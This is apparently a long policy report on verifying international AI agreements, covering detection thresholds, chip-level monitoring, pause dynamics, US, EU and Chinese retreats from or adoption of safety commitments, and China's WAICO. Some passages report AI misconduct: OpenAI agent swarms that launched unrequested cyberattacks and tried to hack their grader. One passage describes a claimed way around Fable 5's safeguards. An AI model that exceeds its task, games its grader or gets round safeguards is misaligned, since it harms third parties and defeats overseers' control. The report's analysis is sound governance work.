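A small example shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to a government, an undetected breakout is worth 14, and a breakout that its rival detects is worth 4. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth:

4 × p + 14 × (1 − p) = 14 − 10p

This is more than 10 whenever p is below 0.4, so cheating pays if the chance of detection is below 40%. If an undetected breakout is worth 20, cheating is worth 20 − 16p, and the threshold rises to 62.5%. In general:

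Detection needed = (undetected breakout − keeping the agreement) ÷ (undetected breakout − detected breakout)

| Value of an undetected breakout | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 14 | 40% |
| 20 | 62.5% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 94% |

A government that believes AI confers lasting dominance is near the bottom of the table. Only near-certain detection would deter it from cheating, and that requires very intrusive monitoring. The same belief makes intrusion harder to accept, because inspectors might learn secrets that could decide who dominates. When American officials say that the winner of the AI race will dominate, they give Beijing a reason to demand stricter inspections of American laboratories.

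A heavier penalty would help deter cheating. If an undetected breakout is worth 20 but a detected one brings a loss of 6, the threshold falls from 62.5% to about 38%. But the penalty has to take effect before the breakout succeeds. Suppose monitors have a 5% chance of discovering a secret programme each month. They then have a 46% chance of finding one that needs a year to succeed, which is enough to deter cheating in the original example. If the programme needs only six months, their chance is 26%, and cheating is worthwhile.

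### What monitors would measure, and what would stay secret

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Monitors would have to establish that a country has described its declared projects accurately and has no undeclared ones. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle catch violations without the others.

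| Layer | What it would examine | What would protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has done | Confidential analysis of the records |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Confidential comparison with the declared work |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, with reruns of some declared work | Secure computers that both sides trust |
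| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Narrow, non-public reporting |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Limits on what interviewers may ask |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted signals reveal | No agreed protection |

For example, a sensor could measure how much power a data centre uses, which indicates how much computing it has done. The operator declares what the chips were working on, and monitors rerun a sample of that work on a small, secure computer to check the result. If the declared work accounts for all the computing, no capacity is left for a secret training run. The rival government learns that the declared and measured computing match without receiving the model.

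Hardware-enabled guarantees would build the checking into the equipment. A separate processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, would produce evidence of what the chip had done or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. Chinese officials are unlikely to trust an American processor to do this, or American officials a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side could supply its own processor, and that the device could lock itself if the processors' results did not match. They also propose examining a random sample of finished devices. If someone had sabotaged a batch of 1,000 and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from that batch, though they would still have to recognise the sabotage.

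Inspectors can check some limits with very little information. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour restricting how much data can flow into and out of a group of chips. To check this, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not efficiently join others in a large training run.

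Process norms raise a different problem, because a government checking a rival's safety tests must know that the tested model is the one the developer releases. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas within chips that run only code both sides have approved. These areas hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer. They could confirm a test result, but a poor test would still be uninformative.

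### Which parts exist today

Governments could start by relying on people, because most of the technical methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, but a government guarding a lead wants to refuse that access. Better devices would let it show compliance while revealing less.

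*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies already record who uses their chips and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters that track computation, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to stop a government from falsifying the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

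Hidden chips are the weakest point in checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has identified data centres holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies can presumably find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips, more of the relevant sites will fall below that size.

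Tracking new chips is easier, because so few factories make them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Nobody yet uses this method for export controls, but existing technology would be enough to build it. The paper suggests tools for enforcing export controls could later support international agreements. Beijing would have reason to be wary of equipment that Washington had designed to keep chips out of China, unless Chinese engineers could examine it and American data centres had to use it too.

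### Why a pause becomes harder to police

An agreement that monitors can enforce when it begins may become unenforceable later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their most advanced AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and it would have less and less to copy.

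Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the model. A country that starts cheating later can therefore cheat faster, and its rival has less time to discover the programme and respond. Gan's illustrative values are 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for an undetected breakout and 1 for a race after detection. The formula above gives a threshold of about 32%. To keep the chance of detection at that level, monitors have to work faster as the pause goes on:

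| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which monitors must find a secret programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

In Gan's example, the best monitoring that both governments would pay for takes 18 months on average to find a programme. After month 18.9, the pause requires better monitoring than that, so voluntary cooperation breaks down even though neither country has moved ahead. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement becomes more valuable to them and lasts until month 25.5.

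Superiority affects this result in two opposite ways. A lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. But the better the leader expects to do in a race, the less the follower has to gain from cooperating. In the main example, each country would get half of the control at stake if they raced. If the leader would get 55%, cooperation lasts only until month 10.8, and at 60% it ends before month three.

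A government must also be willing to carry out the response. When Gan raises the assumed risk of catastrophe in a race to 80%, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart its own programme. No amount of monitoring can then deter cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. At the 32% threshold, about two-thirds of attempted breakouts would still succeed, so the agreement depends on governments weighing the odds as the model assumes. Gan also counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. Adding the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe would probably end cooperation sooner.

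### Agreeing on how the limits end

Before signing an agreement, a government that wants to stay ahead will ask how it can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train a model, with China and the NATO countries as members. The paper surveys earlier treaties on subjects ranging from warships to the ozone layer, and none of them states the conditions under which its limits would no longer be necessary. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early.

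Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

A member could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took roughly that long. If there were no such country, Finke would omit the clause.

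The five-year term is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, though the two proposals are not directly comparable because Finke's cap would allow progress through better algorithms and data, while Gan's pause would stop it. But Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Damage to its reputation is a weak penalty for a government that expects to gain lasting dominance.

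Developers who expected the cap to expire could also spend its last year preparing to race, as Finke acknowledges. A government confident of winning that race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to lapse. Its rival would have to consider this before signing, and could reasonably ask for the cap to continue until both sides agreed to lift it. The leader would then have to accept that its rival could hold it back indefinitely.

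## Whether the United States and its allies kept their AI safety commitments under competition

Before a government signs an agreement, it can check whether the other side kept its earlier promises. The United States, Britain and the European Union made AI safety commitments in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, each had dropped, narrowed or moved to delay some of them, often while talking about economic growth or the race with China.

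Most of these commitments were not legally binding, so a government could retreat from one without breaking it. Competition was one possible reason to retreat, but a new president may also scrap a predecessor's policy, companies may lobby against a rule, and officials may change their minds about the danger. Someone who dislikes a rule for any of these other reasons can still cite China in public. The real reason matters to a rival because competitive pressure will continue after the next election.

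### The promises of 2023

In November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify shared risks and cooperate on policy, but set no deadlines and created no means of enforcement. A smaller group, without China, also agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

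No government has renounced the Bletchley Declaration. The scientific report that the summit commissioned appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. But the emphasis shifted from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi, and by then American officials were publicly dismissing existential risk. The declaration requires so little that governments can easily keep it, so its survival gives a rival almost no evidence of whether the signatories would keep a harder commitment.

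President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed two days before the summit opened, went further by requiring any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The rule bound companies, but any later president could revoke it with another order.

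Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He also told his agencies to plan how to sustain America's global AI dominance (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The White House said that Biden's requirements burdened companies and threatened American AI leadership.

Competition was therefore the official reason for revoking the order, but the timing points to the change of government. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. DeepSeek released R1, which convinced many Americans that China was close behind, on the day of the revocation, too late to have prompted it. Biden was also competing with China. He had imposed sweeping controls on chip exports in October 2022, a year before signing the order, and saw no need to choose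 between the two policies.

A foreign government could reasonably conclude that an American safety rule set by executive order will last only as long as presidents want it. That is a reason to ask for a statute or a treaty, regardless of Trump's motives.

### Paris and the renamed institutes

In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a joint statement at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*).

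Refusing to sign did not break any promise. The statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and many people who worried about severe dangers thought it too weak. The British government's stated objection was similar: the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Britain also wanted to stay close to the United States. The American refusal is better evidence of a change in attitude, because Vance's speech presented safety and winning as competing goals and left little doubt that the administration preferred winning.

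Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that regulation had been used under the guise of national security. The center would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but would also assess foreign systems and resist foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies.

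Both institutes lost part of their remit but kept the work most closely related to the dangers the Bletchley signatories had feared. The American center is now also supposed to defend American industry, which may make its findings less persuasive abroad. Chinese officials, for example, may distrust its tests of DeepSeek's safeguards even if the tests are accurate.

The testing has continued. In spring 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to give the center early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump then signed an executive order on reviewing the most advanced models, less than two weeks after shelving an earlier draft. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides had persuaded him he could not delay a framework indefinitely. The final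 text gives the government access 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. A 90-day wait would equal the lowest recent estimate of the American lead over China, if a company had to hold back a finished model for the whole period.

Biden's order required companies to report, while Trump's, according to Garekar, lets them choose whether to have a review. A developer can therefore refuse a review when it is in a hurry, which is when testing would matter most.

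### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act is the only allied commitment that became a comprehensive law. It took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices began in February 2025. Duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August, including a requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce severe risks. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, were due in August 2026.

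In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It said the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. It also wanted to cut paperwork and make European business more competitive. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause.

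Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when the EU passed the act and when the Commission proposed the delay, so a change of government cannot explain it. Lobbying and worry about competitiveness explain it better, though the unfinished standards were a real obstacle. The worry was mostly about Europe's economy falling behind, not about a contest for military advantage. The duties on the most powerful models, which matter most to the international safety debate, stayed in place.

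### State laws in the same race

Several American states added obligations while the federal government was removing them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

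The federal government tried to stop state AI laws. Trump's allies in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate struck it from a budget bill in July 2025, K-12 Dive reported. The vote was 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold back American companies.

California's legislators put obligations on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are based in the state and bring it a great deal of money, during the same race that the White House cites as a reason not to regulate. A president also cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The laws are still a limited signal to Beijing, because Congress could override them, no state can sign a treaty, and publishing a framework or reporting an accident delays a developer far less than holding back a model.

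### What Anthropic stopped promising

Competition also led a company to weaken a safety commitment. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training if its safety measures failed to keep up with its models' abilities. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. The revised policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

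Anthropic's leaders gave competition as their reason for weakening the company's safety commitment. They were the same leaders as before, and they had not decided that AI was safe. They still held that a lead leaves room for caution, and said they would be careful if the company were far enough ahead.

A government has less excuse than a company for reasoning this way about its own industry, because it can pass a law that slows all domestic competitors together. But it is in much the same position abroad as Anthropic was, because it has no authority over its main rival.

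### Eighteen days in June

The strongest evidence that the US government will sometimes put security ahead of speed comes from June 2026. On 12 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 is a powerful cybersecurity system, and Fable 5 is the public model built on it, with safeguards to block dangerous requests. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), public access to Fable 5 did not return for 18 days.

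The order followed a hurried 24 hours. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed their findings to Bessent. Anthropic disputed the danger the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said this had uncovered only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It added that the US government, Britain's institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a general way through. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if all had to meet the standard behind the order.

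Rasser notes that it remains unclear what the technical details are and whether any third party checked them. The government may have known something it did not disclose.

Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited number of users on 26 June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and lifted the controls on both models four days later. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in return to search for security weaknesses itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Some commentators saw the reversal as a response to fears that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading American model was unavailable, though no official has confirmed this.

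An eighteen-day delay would have used up about a fifth of a three-month US lead, or less than a tenth of a seven-month one. The actual loss was presumably smaller, because the order stopped people from using two models but did not stop Anthropic from working on their successors. The companies and individuals who relied on Fable lost more, as did Anthropic, which by its own account had hundreds of millions of customers for it, while the administration itself lost rather little.

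Under the test used throughout, a rival would ask whether an insincere government would have done the same. One reason it might have is that the order could have been meant to protect the American lead. The Next Web mentions anonymous reports that officials feared a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the flaw. The legal wording also concerns foreigners, not safety. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the ban to foreign nationals from all countries. When Lutnick announced the models' return, he said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), whereas in AI safety the word usually means that a system does what its designers intend.

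The other reason is the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk in March. If officials enjoyed hurting the company, the ban was no sacrifice for them. Rasser thinks it is reasonable to infer animosity, although his argument does not depend on it. The evidence against it is that, according to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so its caution was not limited to Anthropic.

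The shutdown is therefore weak evidence that Washington would make sacrifices for an international norm. It is better evidence that the administration will interrupt a profitable American product when it sees an immediate threat to national security. A rival could expect the administration to honour rules against immediate threats, such as help for hackers, more readily than rules against dangers it calls speculative.

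The episode also bears on whether a president could make private companies obey an agreement with China. Trump's officials made two models unavailable worldwide within hours. Their authority was doubtful because it is unsettled whether letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as an export. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the existing system "wholly inadequate" because the government has no comprehensive AI law and must improvise with export controls. Rasser proposes an agency with a legal duty to review advanced models, emergency powers proportionate to the problem, and a way to recognise allies' reviews. Foreign governments would learn much more from such an agency banning any company that failed a published test than they did from the June order.

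Allies had reason to interpret the order differently than Beijing did. British officials had helped test Fable before its launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else. Any country thinking of building its economy on American models learned that Washington could withdraw them overnight without giving details.

### The call for a slowdown in September

Three months later, several of the people leading AI development asked the government to help slow it. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He had thought the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

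Two things had changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

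He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

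Garekar reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and that Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips they all use, thought the risks were overblown.

Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said "we can put guardrails" but named none, and blamed unidentified "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. On 14 September he told Huang by phone, in front of a conference audience, that the alarm was "a hoax". On social media he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was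 a strong and smart president.

The administration argued mainly that a slowdown would give China the lead, and that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but agreed that losing the lead would threaten national security.

David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, wrote that AI companies set the pace themselves, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected Amodei of regulatory capture, which means using rules to protect established companies from newer ones. He also pointed out that developers would face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

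Sacks was right that the companies had interests at stake. Karpf (2026) made a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. But Karpf concluded that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself, whereas Sacks wanted to leave the matter to the industry. The claim that each company can simply stop is harder to defend. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause seven months earlier because its competitors would not pause with it.

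The argument about China is stronger than Trump's critics tend to admit. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. If China kept advancing at America's usual pace, a seven-month lead would allow only seven months of delay. Amodei maintained that a coordinated strategy need not sacrifice the American lead. Keeping the lead through a delay as long as he wanted would require chip controls to slow China considerably or China to slow down as well.

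This makes it essential to take the third step, working with China on safety, but Trump rejected that too. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2 October 2026) reported his refusal a week after Xi's visit to the White House, although the two presidents had just made some progress on the subject. An administration that fears losing its lead if it slows down alone has a strong reason to explore slowing down with China. Because the administration rejected both, its fear of China looks more like a reason to have no safety policy than a constraint on one.

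### A "morally binding" accord

The White House did respond to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process.

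These are sensible process norms, and outside audits could eventually give foreign governments some evidence. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

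The two sides also disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord "a start". On the same day, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Because OpenAI was one of the companies promising to police themselves, its conduct makes that promise less credible.

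In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He asked for a law that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and he credited the White House with setting up an incident hotline with China. He still wanted to keep the chip controls, so even a prominent advocate of slowing down was asking Beijing to cooperate with a country that would keep restricting its access to chips.

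The September dispute may have mattered more to third states than the accord did. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that even Xi's position contrasted with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". A government will find it harder to persuade others to adopt safety rules if its own leading companies say it is ignoring the danger.

### How much of this was competition

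Competition with China does not by itself prevent a government from making safety rules. Biden pursued both, and California legislated while its companies were competing. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as they say China and European states do. U.S. policy changed in January 2025, when officials took power who thought the risks were exaggerated and the rules expensive. Competition with China gave them a patriotic reason to act on both opinions.

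By September 2026, competition explained more of the US government's resistance to AI rules than it had earlier. Trump was still president, the warnings had become more specific, and much of the industry that usually lobbies against rules was asking for them. Lobbying therefore cannot easily explain why Trump refused, although Huang sided with him. Disbelief in the danger explains part of his refusal, since he called the warnings a hoax, but the reason he gave first and repeated was the US lead over China.

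Concern about risk also created pressure for restraint. Fear of what new models could do to computer networks seems to have prompted the June shutdown, and Amodei asked for a slowdown after watching agents misbehave. If such incidents get worse, they could lead the White House to act as well, most likely through controls on specific threats.

| Commitment | How binding it was | What became of it | Likeliest main cause |
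|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Political statement | Survived, with less attention to catastrophic risk | New governments and changed priorities |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Binding on companies until a president revoked it | Dropped in January 2025 | Change of government |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Political statement | The United States and Britain did not sign | Changed American priorities; British objections to the text |
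| British AI Safety Institute | Government policy | Changed to focus on security; still tests models | Changed priorities after a change of government |
| American AI Safety Institute | Government policy, with voluntary testing | Changed to include promoting American industry; still tests models | Change of government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Law | Delay to high-risk rules; duties for the most powerful models kept | Unfinished standards, lobbying and economic competition |
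| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Company policy | Dropped in February 2026 | Competition between companies |
| Coordinated slowdown, 2026 | Proposal only | Trump rejected it and signed a voluntary accord | Competition with China, and disbelief in the danger |
| State laws, 2025–26 | Law | New duties in California, New York and Illinois | Concern about risk, despite competition |

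## China as competitor and as sponsor of global AI rules

In September 2026, Trump was calling the alarm about AI a hoax while Chinese diplomats were asking the United Nations to govern the technology. The contrast makes China more credible only if a government that wanted nothing except to catch up would have spoken or acted differently, which is the same test applied to American conduct.

### The ambition to lead

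Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, pointed out in late 2025 that China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 named a stronger international position as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, a committee of the Communist Party's senior leaders, that AI was a "strategic lever" in the global technology race. He spoke of a "lead goose effect", after the goose that flies at the front and sets the course for the others. The phrase describes a lead large enough to make other countries follow, much like the aim of the American export programme.

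China's ambition is also military. In 2022 Xi told the party congress to develop unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities faster. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). He also stressed responsible use, so China, like the United States, intends to compete in military AI while discussing rules for it.

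### From an initiative to an organisation in Shanghai

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a meeting on the Belt and Road, China's worldwide infrastructure programme. The initiative called for testing AI systems according to their risk. It also asserted every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed barriers in the supply chain, which would include American chip controls. China released its action plan in July 2025, three days after the American one, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the same day. CSIS notes that the plan made the UN the main forum for AI governance and linked rule-making to closing the digital divide between rich and poor countries.

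Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create WAICO on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (SESEC) reported that eight more countries joined soon afterwards and that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership and governance. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), citing a foreign ministry briefing, reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement.

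The agreement's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", in the words of Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Beijing says it will focus on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China has announced no plan for WAICO to inspect laboratories or limit what they build.

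WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although Chinese diplomats still say that the UN should be the main channel. The two are formally compatible, because WAICO's members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But China will have more influence in a body it founded and hosts than among the UN's 193 members.

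At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency responses to AI dangers and for humans to keep the final decision in military matters. He also condemned exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and said every country had the right to choose its AI products according to its needs and the market, Xinhua reported. His speech, like Vice Foreign Minister Ma's a year earlier, combined safety proposals with positions that would help Chinese companies buy chips and sell models.

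### What UN rules would cost a country that is behind

China can support many safety rules without any immediate disadvantage because the leading country would have to obey them first. Suppose governments agreed on three months of outside testing for any model above a certain level of ability, and developers stopped all other work while they waited. Suppose also that American companies have just reached that level, and Chinese companies are seven months behind and moving at the same pace.

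For the first seven months, the rule would delay only American companies, shrinking the gap from seven months to four. During that time, a sincere Chinese government would look the same as an insincere one. Once Chinese models reached the threshold, Chinese companies would also wait three months if Beijing kept its word, and the gap would return to seven. Otherwise, China would keep the gain. In practice, developers would keep working during the tests, so the gain would be smaller, but Chinese companies would still face the delay later than American ones.

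The choice of forum lowers the risk to China of supporting global AI rules. The UN's new dialogue on AI cannot compel anyone and does not cover military uses. In the Security Council, China could veto any binding rule it disliked. American opposition also lowers the risk, because Beijing can endorse a strict framework, expect Washington to block it, and take credit for the endorsement without having to comply.

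China could have more to lose from supporting the UN if that support led to inspections, which it would find hard to accept given its emphasis on sovereignty. It would also have more to lose if Chinese laboratories took the lead. If China were ahead and still asked for the same testing rule, it would be much more believable than it is today.

### What Beijing has asked of its own companies

China's domestic rules are better evidence of its priorities than its diplomacy is, because companies have to obey them. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. A government that cared only about speed would not have held back its leading companies while ChatGPT was spreading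 abroad.

The delay shows that Beijing will give up some speed for control, but a government worried about dissent would have made the same choice as one worried about dangerous AI. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China has so far treated model safety mainly as a way to protect the regime. They cite a safety benchmark from a government think tank that grades models on "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and historical issues. The 2023 rules also exempt models that developers do not offer to the public, so the rules do little about a powerful system that escapes control inside a laboratory, one of the main dangers the Bletchley signatories discussed.

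Chinese guidance on severe risks is mostly voluntary. On 14 September 2026, the authorities published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks and recommendations for dealing with them (Zhang 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had promised through an industry association to employ safety teams and to test their models by attacking them. Outsiders can't judge whether a company has kept such a promise unless it publishes its test results. By Anthropic's count, few leading Chinese laboratories had done so by 2025.

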